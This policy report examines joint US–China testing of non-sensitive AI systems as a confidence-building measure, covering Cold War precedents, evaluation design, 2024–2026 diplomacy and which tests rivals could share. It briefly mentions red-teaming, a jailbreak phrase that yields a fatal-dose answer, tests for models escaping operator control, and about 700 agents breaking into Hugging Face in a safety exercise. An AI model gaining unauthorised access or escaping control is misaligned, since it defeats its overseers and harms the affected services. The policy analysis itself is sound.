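# Joint US–China Testing of Non-Sensitive AI Systems as a Confidence-Building Measure

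## Joint testing and confidence-building measures

Under a proposal for joint AI testing, the US and Chinese governments, or institutes acting for them, would agree on an AI system, a way to test it and rules for reporting the results, and would then compare their findings. The proposal covers only non-sensitive systems and tests, whose disclosure would give the other country little military, intelligence or commercial advantage. The main aim is for each country to learn how the other judges whether an AI system is safe, so that each is less likely to misread what the other is doing. Finding faults in the system being tested is a secondary aim.

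As of early November 2026, there is no public record of the US and Chinese governments jointly testing a non-sensitive AI system. They have begun a dialogue, however, which US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said will cover how to assess advanced models before deployment (EconoTimes, *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*, 2026).

The case for joint testing rests mostly on the danger of neither side knowing anything about the other's testing. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) argues that leaders in that position will assume the other side has dropped safety to build the most powerful system first. A government that believes this has a reason to hurry too. Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, does not expect talks about testing to make either government trust the other's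 intentions. He thinks they can still be useful, and hopes they will give each side confidence that the people on the other side understand the technology and its risks. An American official cannot take a Chinese official's word that China tests for a particular danger, but over the course of a dialogue can often tell whether anyone on the Chinese side has thought hard about it.

Sheehan proposes only an exchange of testing methods. Castro (2025), in *China US Can Compete and Cooperate on AI*, also names red-team testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. The Chinese state newspaper China Daily carried similar language in June 2026, quoting a commentator, Teng, who listed "model safety testing" among the shared risks on which the two countries could cooperate without conceding anything.

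### What a confidence-building measure is

A confidence-building measure is a step that rival states take to reduce misunderstanding and accidental conflict, usually by sharing information or making their behaviour predictable, without limiting arms. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre trace the practice to the Cold War in *AI and International Stability* (2021), a report for the Center for a New American Security. After the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, American and Soviet leaders accepted that they might one day fight, but they shared an interest in preventing an accidental war. In June 1963 they agreed to set up a hotline. The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, perhaps the clearest example of a confidence-building measure, restricted dangerous manoeuvres and harassment between the two navies, gave ships a way to announce their movements, and set up regular consultations, without reducing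 either fleet. Three years later a European security conference in Helsinki formalised the concept.

Arms control requires more than confidence-building measures do, because states must agree not to develop, field or use some weapon, and each usually wants proof that the other has complied. AI is hard to cover with such agreements because it has so many uses, most of them civilian. As Horowitz said in a panel discussion, "it's not like we had arms control for electricity" (CNAS, *Transcript from Artificial Intelligence and the Role of Confidence-Building Measures*, 2021). Confidence-building measures are also easier to enter, since many are voluntary and governments can start small and drop a measure if it does not work.

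Confidence-building measures often fail or work only in part. The United States and China signed agreements on military encounters at sea and in the air in 1998 and 2014, but the incidents continued. When a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in February 2023, the Chinese military refused a hotline call from the US defence secretary. A series of such measures on the border between India and China did not prevent the fighting of 2020, though Horowitz and Scharre think they probably reduced the deaths, since both sides mostly refrained from using firearms. Horowitz, Kahn and Mahoney warned in *The Future of Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) that the Cold War measures were unlikely to succeed today without adaptation.

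### How AI testing came into it

Horowitz and Scharre worried that competition could lead militaries to field AI systems without enough testing. Machine learning systems can perform well in the laboratory and then fail badly when conditions change. Careful testing finds some of these failures, but it takes time. A military that suspects its rival of rushing a system into service may cut its own testing short to avoid falling behind. The rival reasons the same way, and both field systems they haven't tested properly.

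To ease that pressure, Horowitz and Scharre suggested that governments publicly stress the importance of testing, publish how their testing process works without revealing technical details, promote international testing standards, and support shared civilian research on AI safety. None of these is a joint test, though the shared civilian research comes closest. They compared it to the 1975 Apollo–Soyuz mission, a joint American and Soviet space flight.

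They acknowledged that if the measures succeed, the rival's military AI will work better, and a government will then have to decide whether it fears a reliable enemy system more than an accident-prone one. This dilemma is milder for civilian systems. A 2024 CNAS commentary called sharing AI testing standards between the two countries politically achievable, partly because it is mostly a civilian matter.

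By 2023 attention had moved to foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. OpenAI's geopolitics team and a security research lab at Berkeley held a workshop on confidence-building measures for these models, with participants from AI companies, government, universities and civil society. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie et al., 2023) presents the results. The measures include hotlines, the sharing of incident reports, watermarks on AI-generated content, and "system cards", in which developers describe a model's intended uses, limitations and test results. Two others, collaborative red teaming and the sharing of datasets and evaluations, directly concern testing.

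Shoker and colleagues wanted joint red-teaming exercises partly to back up system cards, which outsiders usually cannot check because they lack access to the underlying model. A rival state may also have reasons to exaggerate or play down what its model can do. Shoker and colleagues also expected the exercises to teach officials about the risks first-hand, since probing a foundation model requires little background in machine learning. One precedent they cited was Locked Shields, a cyber defence exercise run by a NATO-affiliated centre, which drew over two thousand experts from thirty-two countries in 2022. Those countries were on friendly terms, however, and the researchers conceded that even a simulation can be hard to organise where trust is low.

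Sharing datasets had a narrower purpose. Companies would pool examples of requests that a model should refuse, to give them a common way to measure whether refusals work and to help small developers who cannot afford panels of outside experts. American export rules restrict some weapons-related information, so Shoker and colleagues saw less risk in starting with public material. Elsewhere in the proceedings, they noted that some people imagine allies and adversaries developing baseline tests together, which is about as close as either document comes to proposing joint US–China testing.

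All this assumed that safety research and performance research are separate enough for states to share the first while keeping the second to themselves. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) disputes this. A test of how well a model helps with cyberattacks could also be used to train a model in cyberattacks, and training models on human ratings, which developers do to make them behave, will instil whatever values the developer prefers. The objection is convincing for cyber tests but less so for a set of questions about cough medicine, which might at most help somebody build a slightly better medical chatbot.

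### The parts of an evaluation

An evaluation is a structured measurement of what an AI system can do or how safely it behaves. Shoker and colleagues point out that a model's capabilities, such as explaining nuclear physics, can improve with little change in its safety mitigations, such as refusing to give details of bomb-building.

Suppose, in an example with invented numbers, that American and Chinese testers want to know how often a chatbot gives wrong medical advice in English and in Chinese. They first agree on which version of the model to test, whether it has web search, and which safety filters it uses. Then they write test items, say 200 questions about doses and drug interactions, each in both languages. They keep some of these secret as held-out items so that no developer can train a model on them beforehand. Next, they agree on elicitation, which means the prompting, tools and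 tuning that bring out the most a model can do. Testers push as hard as they can when testing for dangerous abilities, but here they might just ask questions as a worried parent would. Finally, doctors score each answer against an agreed key.

The American team finds 6% of the English answers wrong and 15% of the Chinese ones. Such a gap is expected, since models do not perform equally well across languages. The Chinese team runs the same questions and also gets 6% for English, but 8% for Chinese. With 200 questions, a measured rate of 15% has a standard error of √(0.15 × 0.85 / 200), or about 2.5 percentage points, so the seven-point difference between the teams' Chinese results is unlikely to be due to chance. The Chinese testers may have phrased their prompts more naturally, or the two groups of doctors may follow different clinical guidelines, so that one accepted answers the other marked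 wrong. Finding out which would teach each side a good deal about how the other tests, without either revealing much.

How easily outsiders can run such a test depends on whether the model is open-weight or closed. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, so anyone can download it, run it on their own machines and alter it without the developer learning who tested it or how. A closed model is available only through the developer's service. Outside testers normally have black-box access, so they can send inputs and read outputs but cannot see the parameters, and the developer can see what they ask. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) notes that Chinese companies release almost all of their models openly. The most advanced American models are closed. American testers can therefore examine most Chinese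 models without asking permission, but Chinese testers cannot examine the most advanced American models in the same way.

### Four levels of cooperation

Proposals for cooperation on testing differ mainly in how much each side exposes. The least exposing option is to exchange methods without running a shared test. In *America and China Can Make AI Safer*, Knight and Singer (2026) suggest that the two countries discuss how to organise a red team, how to use AI models as testers, and how to keep a laboratory secure during trials of whether AI helps people do dangerous biology. Each country would withhold the exact prompts that make models misbehave and the biological knowledge that marks a model as unsafe. RAND prefers even less sensitive subjects, such as incident reporting and risk management, on which it thinks the United States could learn from China.

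In parallel testing, each country runs tests at home using a similar method and may share the results. A government that shares them reveals its scores and something about its standards. But it can report selectively, and the other side can check the results only if it can run the same model.

Jointly testing a public or third-party model removes that difficulty, because neither side has to hand over a system of its own. Both run the same system by the same agreed method and compare results. The medical chatbot would belong here if it were an open-weight model from a European company. The two sides do reveal their skill as testers, through the questions they choose to ask and how much they elicit from the model. How much that matters depends on the subject of the test, and Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) have examined which subjects are safe enough for rivals to share.

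The two countries would reveal the most to each other if each tested the other's closed models. The tester may find weaknesses it could exploit later, or collect enough outputs for distillation, which means training its own model on them to copy the original's abilities. The developer sees every question the tester asks. The closest Cold War counterpart is the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet teams measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites.

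Joint US–China testing of AI systems looks remote at present. MacCarthy and Schonander report that the head of Anthropic, the American developer of Claude Mythos, refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to the model, and they would keep access to American models off the agenda. Rival companies within the United States also find such arrangements difficult. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #82* that Anthropic and OpenAI came close in 2026 to agreeing to stress-test each other's models, which were already available to the public.

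### How a test might build trust, and how it might fail

Supporters claim several distinct benefits, and a test could deliver one without the others. The most modest, and the one Sheehan has in mind, is learning about the other side's methods. A second is that experts who have worked together once can reach each other later, when the matter is more urgent. RAND bases this claim on the American effort to share locking technology for nuclear weapons, which went better with the Soviet Union, where there was a history of contact, than with China or Pakistan, where there was none. A case supports the claim if the same people, or at least the same institutions, later did something harder together.

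Joint testing would also force the two sides to agree on definitions. A scoring key has to define terms such as "unsafe", "refusal" and "jailbreak" (a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards), which a diplomatic meeting can leave undefined. Knight and Singer blame the failure of the first official dialogue, in Geneva in May 2024, on Washington sending technical experts while Beijing sent diplomats. They want the next attempt to be based on a shared vocabulary.

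The remaining benefit is the costly signal, an action that a government would not take unless it meant what it said. Committing scarce experts and publishing an unflattering result would both count. Horowitz and Scharre make the related argument that public statements about testing carry more weight when a government also invests heavily in testing.

The less sensitive the test, the less each government gives up by taking part, and the less its participation proves. The two governments could test a harmless chatbot and announce that they had cooperated on AI safety, purely for show, without changing how they treat the systems that worry them. Signs of this would be a test whose result nobody doubted in advance, or one with no follow-up.

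Leakage is the opposite danger, and it grows with the value of what the two countries share. As a rule of thumb, Sheehan suggests that a country should want even its adversaries to have a technique that makes a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable. The rule is sensible, but someone has to estimate both numbers beforehand, and the rivals may disagree on them. RAND accepts that Chinese researchers would probably make most of the same discoveries eventually, but still thinks a lead of a few months could matter.

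The hardest failure to detect is false reassurance. A developer might submit a more cautious version of a model than the one it sells. Even a fair result can mislead if officials treat good behaviour on medical questions as evidence about untested military systems. Horowitz and Scharre, writing about markings that would show how autonomous a weapon is, warned that a signal the other side trusts but misunderstands could be more dangerous than no signal. Even a real safety improvement could encourage riskier behaviour. American officials declined to share locks for nuclear weapons with Pakistan partly because they feared that better control would lead Pakistan to keep its weapons at higher readiness. RAND sees the same risk if somewhat safer AI encourages a military to rely on it sooner.

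## What the two governments have agreed on AI testing, 2024 to 2026

By early December 2026 the American and Chinese governments had agreed to hold talks on AI and to warn each other of serious AI incidents. They had not publicly agreed to anything about testing. The closest either had come was on 10 November, when Treasury Secretary Bessent said in a speech that he expected the two countries to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release.

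### Geneva and Lima, 2024

The first official dialogue on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, led to no known agreement, and the channel did not continue after the administration changed in Washington the following January. Knight and Singer attributed this to American technical experts having faced Chinese diplomats. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a 2026 briefing on the agencies involved in both countries, gives a different account. Officials from the National Security Council and the State Department led the American delegation, and the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese one. Neither delegation came from an institution that could test advanced models or had authority over them.

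The two accounts do not quite contradict each other. The American leaders held technology posts and may well have looked like experts next to officials from a regional department, but somebody can know technology policy without knowing how to run an evaluation. The Asia Society account names the offices, so it is easier to check, and it seems more likely to be right. If it is, both countries need to send different people next time, whereas Knight and Singer's account implies that only China does.

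Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima, six months after the Geneva meeting, that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. In the summer of 2026, the Asia Society still counted this as the only concrete understanding on AI between the two governments. The understanding did not require either government to show the other anything, so it set no precedent for testing.

### From Beijing to Washington, May to September 2026

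Presidents Trump and Xi agreed on a new dialogue when they met in Beijing in May 2026. The Chinese government announced it as a formal outcome of the summit, but Washington had issued no matching statement by the time the Asia Society published its briefing. In CNBC remarks quoted in The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, Bessent said he doubted there would be any discussions if China were ahead. He said the United States would put "U.S. best practices, U.S. values" into the guardrails and then take them to the rest of the world. His plan would export American standards rather than compare them with China's.

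The new dialogue first met in September, in the United States. *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry placed it "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism" and that it took place during the eighth round of those consultations. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report in the Taiwanese newspaper UDN, names Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng as the two leaders. The men who negotiate tariffs therefore also led the AI talks, which matters for the later dispute over chips.

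Xi then visited Washington for three days, and on 26 September both governments said they would set up a channel for handling AI incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The White House said the two leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but Chinese accounts continued to call it artificial intelligence. Gilad Abiri's opinion article in Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), says the Chinese version of the terms consists of a channel for AI-related incidents and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with another meeting in November. Testing could fit under "risks and benefits", but the phrase does not commit either government to discussing it.

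The name may affect what the officials discuss. A dialogue on superintelligence is presumably about each country's most powerful systems, which are the ones it least wants the other to examine. It would not be a natural place to arrange a test of a medical chatbot.

To make the incident channel work, the two governments would have to solve some of the same problems as in joint testing, though the channel is not a form of testing either. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist whose work the Asia Society briefing also draws on, told the American broadcaster VOA that one likely trigger for a warning would be an AI agent, a program that works with little supervision, gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country. Nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models had recently broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, during a safety exercise.

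Triolo said each government would need to require its own companies to report serious incidents before it could send such a warning. The two would then have to agree how serious an incident must be before one tells the other, and would probably need technical staff to run the channel. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, expected them to concentrate on incidents that do grave physical or economic damage, such as an AI system accidentally launching a cyberattack that knocks out a hospital. Agreeing on a threshold like that would help officials decide what a test should measure, and the technical staff would already have contacts on the other side if their governments later wanted to try one.

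### Bessent's offer and the Shenzhen meeting

*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, quotes Bessent's November speech to the National Committee on US–China Relations in New York. He said Washington expected the two countries to exchange "best practices" for testing advanced models before developers release them. He also said the two sides had agreed to establish the incident channel, so the channel was a joint commitment, while the exchange on testing was something the American side expected.

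His language had also changed since May. He had earlier talked about American practices and values, whereas an exchange implies that China has practices worth hearing about.

The offer was reported slightly differently to Chinese-speaking audiences. Phoenix TV's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026) says Bessent hopes to exchange 大模型测试规范, roughly "norms for testing large models", and omits that the testing would come before release. Companies can choose whether to adopt a "best practice", whereas 规范 usually means a rule or specification that people are supposed to follow. This is a Hong Kong broadcaster's summary, not a government text, so it cannot show what Chinese officials think they are discussing. Still, the two terms fit the two countries' systems, since China requires companies to test and register models while US developers submit to government tests voluntarily. Negotiators who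 don't compare the terms could talk about different things without realizing it.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, alongside a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Press accounts of the Chinese statement mention an action plan for a relationship of "strategic stability" and the need to keep AI under human control, but not testing. The White House had not published its own statement when CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* appeared shortly after the meeting. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Bessent said on American television the next day that the presidents had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions, but no written statement included this.

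Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) compares Bessent's account with one from Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency. Bessent described an agreement between the two presidents, but Xinhua reported only that Xi had told Trump the two countries should work together to prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control. Since the two governments published such different accounts of a single sentence about military AI, they would do well to write down the terms of any joint test before they start.

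That week, Trump told the assembled leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. But he then told Fox News, according to CNA, that he and Xi both wanted moderate regulation for safety and would work on it together.

UDN reported that the two governments had confirmed a second round of the dialogue for 27 November, with preparations under way inside the trade mechanism, but there is no public account of whether the meeting took place or what it discussed. On 24 November, Abiri wrote in Caixin as though the dialogue had not yet addressed developers' duties before release. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Florida on 14 and 15 December, their fourth meeting since May, according to Dnews' *Ο Τραμπ δεν αναμένει τον Πούτιν στη Σύνοδο των G20 στη Φλόριντα*, which drew on an Associated Press dispatch.

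### From exchanging practices to a joint test

Two governments can exchange testing practices without testing anything. For the medical chatbot, American and Chinese officials might each explain how many questions they ask, how they keep some of them secret and who marks the answers, but neither side would have seen the other use these methods. Even if the descriptions matched, there could still be the sort of difference that produced two error rates for the same Chinese answers, and the governments would discover it only if both teams ran the test.

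To get from an exchange to a joint test, the governments would have to do at least the following:

1. Name an institution on each side, and give its staff permission to work with the other.
2. Choose a system that both can lawfully use, and fix its version, tools and safety filters.
3. Agree on the questions and the scoring key, on who holds the held-out items, and on how hard the testers may push.
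4. Settle who sees the raw answers, what the two sides will publish, and whether either can block publication.
5. Run the test, compare the results and look for the causes of any differences.

Nothing on the public record shows that they have done any of these. Choosing the questions is technical work that competent people could probably finish in a few weeks. Permission and publication are harder, as events in Washington in 2026 show. The Commerce Department used export regulations to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 model, out of concern that foreign adversaries might get around its safeguards. An order like that rules out Chinese testers, whatever the test method. In June, officials reportedly told CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, to stop publishing its model evaluations while the administration implemented a new executive order. During such a pause, the centre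 can hardly promise a Chinese partner that it will publish a joint result.

### Who would do the testing

According to the Asia Society, CAISI has more expertise in testing advanced models than any other part of the US government, and any serious exchange on testing would need it. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google and xAI have voluntarily agreed to let CAISI evaluate their models, but it cannot license a model or stop its release. It also has little political protection. In April 2026 the White House forced out its new head, Collin Burns, four days into the job because he had previously worked at Anthropic. Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official, replaced him.

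Other agencies have more power or hold more secrets. The National Security Agency, which does electronic spying and cyber defence, will insist on a large role in evaluating the most capable models, but an intelligence agency is an awkward choice for a first meeting with China. The Office of the National Cyber Director helped draft the June executive order and wants to lead on advanced models, although it usually works on protecting networks. The Energy Department and its nuclear security agency have been testing Anthropic's models in a Top Secret setting since April 2024 to see whether they could help somebody build a nuclear or radiological weapon.

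Under the June order, security agencies working with CAISI are to devise a classified benchmark of models' cyber abilities, and developers may give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before releasing it. The benchmark is secret because a published threshold could reveal what the United States can do in cyber operations. Bessent proposed to exchange practices for testing models before release, but his government cannot describe its official procedure to China in any detail. American officials could still discuss general methods and tests in fields other than cyber.

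Bessent also does not control CAISI, which does the testing and belongs to Howard Lutnick's Commerce Department. He runs the Treasury, which has traditionally had little to do with AI, and his small staff has to coordinate all the other agencies. In November he said he was frustrated with the Commerce Department's delays in restricting exports of certain Nvidia chips. By 20 November he had played down the disagreement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. But Guo Shan of the consultancy Hutong Research told CNA that the Chinese could see an internal fight in Washington and did not know whom to talk to.

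The closest China has to a counterpart to CAISI is the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of research institutions that includes the Shanghai AI Laboratory. It has technical experts but no power to regulate. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, has that power but shares responsibility for AI with the ministries for industry, science, foreign affairs and state security, among others. The Asia Society finds that none of these agencies is clearly in charge of assessing the risks of the most advanced models.

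Sheehan writes that Chinese regulators have spent four years building a system of mandatory model registration and testing, backed by technical standards that experts from industry, universities and government write together. The early rules mainly controlled what AI systems put online, so much of their testing experience concerns forbidden content. American officials have little use for those content rules, and cannot talk freely about their own cyber tests. The regulators' more recent work, on labelling AI-generated material and on companion chatbots, looks like easier common ground.

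The Asia Society calls the general problem an "expertise-authority gap". In both countries, the people who know most about testing models tend to lack the authority to make decisions, while the agencies with that authority tend to lack the knowledge. So when the two presidents endorse a dialogue, there may be nobody able to use it for sustained work. In its briefing, the Asia Society blames this gap for the end of the Geneva channel, although it accepts that mistrust and rivalry are more fundamental obstacles.

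This account convincingly explains why the governments would struggle to agree on when a dangerous model may go on sale, but the problem it describes is less of an obstacle to a joint test of something harmless. No release would depend on the outcome, so the testers would not need the power to block one. They would need a senior official to approve the test and keep supporting it if a newspaper or a member of Congress objected. CAISI's recent history suggests that an American official would worry mainly about whether that support would last.

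### Technical exchange or safety in parallel

The Asia Society wants expert bodies in the two countries to compare evaluations through a standing channel, with security and diplomatic officials overseeing them. It expects this to take at least a year or two, and would begin with risks that both governments already recognise, such as cyberattacks and the misuse of biology. But its briefing also calls cyber a particularly sensitive subject, given Chinese operations against American infrastructure and accusations that Chinese developers copied American models by distillation. Nuclear, biological and chemical misuse looks like a more promising subject, because China's own AI safety framework lists it and neither government wants third parties to get such weapons.

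A standing channel would give officials time to build on small results. Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, told VOA that even a modest agreement could lay a foundation for later cooperation. Former American officials have made a more self-interested case, that talks give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). That argument may persuade sceptical Americans, but Chinese officials who read it will take it as a reason to say less.

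Sheehan offers an alternative he calls "AI safety in parallel". Each country would reduce the risks from its own systems out of self-interest, whatever the other does, and the most important decisions would be domestic. Contact between the two would help each side improve at safety and see roughly what the other was doing. Binding agreements would be a bonus. This approach can survive a bad year in relations because neither government's safety work depends on the other's.

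Sheehan would use the official dialogue for some difficult subjects, including how to test whether a model can discover new pathogens or deliberately escape its operator's control. If that proved too risky, officials could discuss their broader approaches instead. He would leave less sensitive matters to Track II dialogues, which are unofficial talks between experts, so a joint test of a harmless system might fit better there. He also expects to learn from Chinese researchers, who have done inventive work with far less computing power, and he does not assume that the American lead in safety testing will last.

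The weakness is that each government hears only what the other chooses to tell it. Sheehan would rely on officials to judge how well their counterparts understand a risk, and he concedes that the approach might not be enough. A joint test would give each side somewhat better evidence, because each could watch the other's testers work. It would still not show whether either government tests its most powerful models, the uncertainty most likely to make the other side hurry.

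Others doubt that much of this will happen. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the modest results of September may already be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow. He believes the United States is ahead but China is near enough to think it can catch up, and that neither position encourages openness. Even so, he told a panel that the dialogue could help both governments understand the risks and could work as a confidence-building measure. Events since then have mostly supported his caution. A small test of a harmless model would require much less of the two governments than the agreements McGuire has in mind, but that has been true since 2024 and they have not arranged one, so keeping the demands small is evidently not enough to make a test happen.

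### Chips for safety

Some Americans fear that China will offer to do more on AI safety in exchange for looser US controls on advanced chips. Sheehan says American officials should walk away if that is all their counterparts want. He argues that making AI safe is a long and unsettled research problem, and that a government working on it half-heartedly, as a concession, will not get far. In joint testing, a government that took part to get chips would have much more reason to produce an agreeable result than to look for faults.

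The AI dialogue runs inside the trade consultations, whose purpose is bargaining, and He Lifeng and Bessent discuss both tariffs and AI testing there. This makes it difficult to keep the two subjects apart. The arrangement's one advantage is that both men have real authority and meet often. The Geneva delegations had no technical institutions behind them and, as it turned out, little lasting political support.

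Chinese officials and state media object that the United States asks for cooperation while trying to hold China back. China Daily's *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026), an editorial published two days after Bessent's speech, called it contradictory to promote cooperation on AI while restricting high-technology exports to China. Within the week, on 16 November, the Commerce Department added another such restriction. To stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips through data centres in third countries, it tightened its rules to require licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. China's commerce ministry expressed strong dissatisfaction and threatened countermeasures. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met.

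The Chinese complaint has some force when applied to testing. The United States is asking China to explain how it examines its models, while former American officials say openly that such talks reveal China's weaknesses and the administration says it means to stay ahead. A Chinese official could reasonably suspect that the safety questions are meant to help the United States compete. The American reply, which Bessent made about the military understanding, is that some precautions have nothing to do with competition. That is a fair reply, since the two superpowers set up the Cold War hotline during an arms race. It is most convincing for tests whose results would help neither side's chip or weapons programmes, and less convincing as the tests get closer to the systems both countries are competing to build.

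China's commerce ministry was still accusing Washington of double standards shortly before the Florida summit, according to Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* (2026). The trade truce expires on 10 January 2027. Because the AI dialogue depends on the same negotiators and mechanism as the truce, it may not last long if the truce lapses.

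## Which AI systems are non-sensitive enough to test together

Before American and Chinese testers can run a test together, someone has to decide what each side can safely show the other. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) addresses this question for AI safety research in general. Governments and universities already have rules for working with foreign partners, such as checking a researcher's military links or consulting export lists, but few of these rules account for how a particular technology works. The paper therefore sets out four risks specific to AI safety research and uses them to judge four kinds of joint work, including evaluation.

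Their judgements rest on reasoning and examples, not measurement. All 22 worked at Western institutions, so a Chinese list of risks might differ somewhat. They also considered only whether each kind of work is safe to share, not its benefits.

### The four risks

Safety research can make AI more capable in general, which a government may not want, especially if it hoped to be the only one with the new ability. Testing seldom improves capabilities directly, because measuring a model does not change it. It can improve them indirectly by leading developers to compete for high scores on a difficult benchmark, though that competition may be useful if the benchmark measures safety.

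Joint work can also help a rival catch up, and testing carries more of this risk because it involves elicitation, or finding ways to draw out a model's full abilities. Researchers found some years ago that telling a language model to "think step by step" greatly improved its answers on many tasks, and some developers now build that instruction into their models. An American tester who shared a new technique like this while explaining a test would also be revealing how to improve a model's performance. Numerical tests for dangerous abilities carry a further risk because a laboratory that wants such an ability can use the scores to track its progress. Sheehan likewise sees a fine line, in some areas, between working out how to test for a capability and working out how to build it.

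Some research would reveal secrets that have little to do with AI. To estimate how much damage an AI system could do to a country's computer networks, researchers may need to know where those networks are weak, and few governments would tell a rival that.

Lastly, a hostile partner may use the work to do harm. It could hide a backdoor in software that both sides use, or misuse computers lent for the project. Writing test questions together creates little opportunity for this, but running a joint test may create much more, because the partner may need privileged access to the other side's testing systems and to the model.

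### Why evaluations are harder to share

Bucknall and colleagues think rivals would find it easier to cooperate on verification and protocols than on evaluations. Verification means checking an existing claim about an AI system. If a developer says it trained a model on certain data, for example, an inspector confirms or refutes the claim and need not learn anything else. But inspectors who enter a data centre will see its security, and a partner who helps build the checking tools could plant a flaw that lets it fake compliance later. The researchers suggest developing such tools in public and paying outsiders to find faults in them.

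Protocols are written procedures and best practices, such as a common definition of an AI incident. Writing them together reveals little because they mostly record what both sides already know, although governments and companies use standards talks to favour their own interests.

Shared infrastructure is harder because it has so many uses. A computing cluster built for safety research could also train a dangerous model. Testing software is less of a worry. Rivals could probably share general frameworks for evaluating models, such as Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot, without exposing much. In the medical chatbot example, both teams could run their questions through the same public software, which would remove one possible cause of their different results.

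The researchers place evaluations, like infrastructure, among the harder areas for cooperation, though they don't advise against joint work on either. They make an exception for non-sensitive capabilities, but only regarding the risk of helping a rival, since better methods for testing harmless abilities may not include any techniques worth stealing. On the separate risk of exposing secrets, they note that a test for false or biased content needs no sensitive information. Neither point addresses the risk of giving a rival access to one's testing systems. Using an open-weight model largely addresses that risk, because each team can run its own copy on its own machines. Allied institutes have used open-weight models in their own joint tests.

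### The system, the test and the result

A joint test exposes the test method and the result as well as the AI system, and any of the three can be sensitive. Labeling the system sensitive or non-sensitive, as people tend to do, therefore does not settle whether rivals can test it together.

Testing an open-weight chatbot can reveal sensitive information even though the chatbot itself contains no secrets. If government biologists test whether it could help somebody grow a dangerous virus, their questions and scoring key will show which steps they think are difficult. This is why the US Energy Department uses a Top Secret setting to test whether commercial models could help with nuclear weapons.

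Even harmless test questions can reveal sensitive information about the model being tested. If Chinese testers put 200 questions about cough medicine to an unreleased American model, they would learn how fast it answers, how well it handles the Chinese language and what it refuses to discuss. If they could ask many thousands of questions, they could also use the answers to train their own model to imitate it, a technique called distillation.

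Even a public model and a public set of questions can produce a sensitive result. Suppose the testers find a phrase that makes the model recommend a fatal dose. Clinics may already be using the model, and nobody can recall the copies. The two governments could safely publish the error rate, but they should send the phrase to the developer before publishing it.

One sensitive part can make a whole test unacceptable, but the two sides can often solve this by changing that part alone. The Open Skies Treaty, under which countries fly unarmed observation aircraft over each other's territory, offers a model. Bucknall and colleagues point out that the aircraft may carry only certified sensors with a resolution fixed in advance, so each country knows how much the other will see. Testers could similarly agree to exchange error rates and a few sample answers, but not full transcripts.

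### What each country already tests for

It also helps if both countries care about the subject of the test. In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) looked for common ground in 30 Chinese and 14 American documents, read in the original languages. These included regulations, technical standards, company white papers and the papers that accompany new models. The researchers picked out 430 passages about particular risks or ways of governing AI, then rated the overlap between the two countries' views as strong, moderate or weak.

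They found strong overlap on the risks that AI systems would be unreliable and that users would know too little about how the systems work. The overlap was moderate on bias and dangerous capabilities and weak on privacy.

The two countries' documents agreed only moderately on evaluations. Both called for standard methods and for testing before and after release, but they differed on what to test. The American documents stressed help with weapons and cyberattacks, while Chinese testing focused more on forbidden content. A benchmark from a think tank under China's industry ministry included hazardous chemicals among its more than 20 items, but classed them under "content security", alongside gambling and pornography. An American tester and a Chinese tester using that benchmark could therefore mark the same model's answer to the same question differently. The American would check whether the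 model makes a chemical weapon easier to build than an internet search would, while the Chinese tester would check whether it produces illegal content.

Siddiqui and colleagues recommend that technical talks on standards avoid national security issues and deal mainly with the safety of commercial products, including reliability, robustness and adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a system fail. Companies from both countries sell abroad and could use common standards. The paper would leave tests for dangerous capabilities to the official dialogue between the governments. A joint test of a non-sensitive system fits much better with the standards talks, even if the governments organise it.

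The evidence is dated, since the researchers collected the documents in April 2024. Of the 189 American passages, 161 came from nine executive-branch documents, above all President Biden's order on AI, which President Trump has since rescinded. The findings on reliability and on informing users have probably held up better than the rest, because the American evidence for both comes from a risk framework by the standards agency NIST, not from Biden's order. The researchers also settled disagreements by discussion and did not measure how consistently different readers would classify the same passage.

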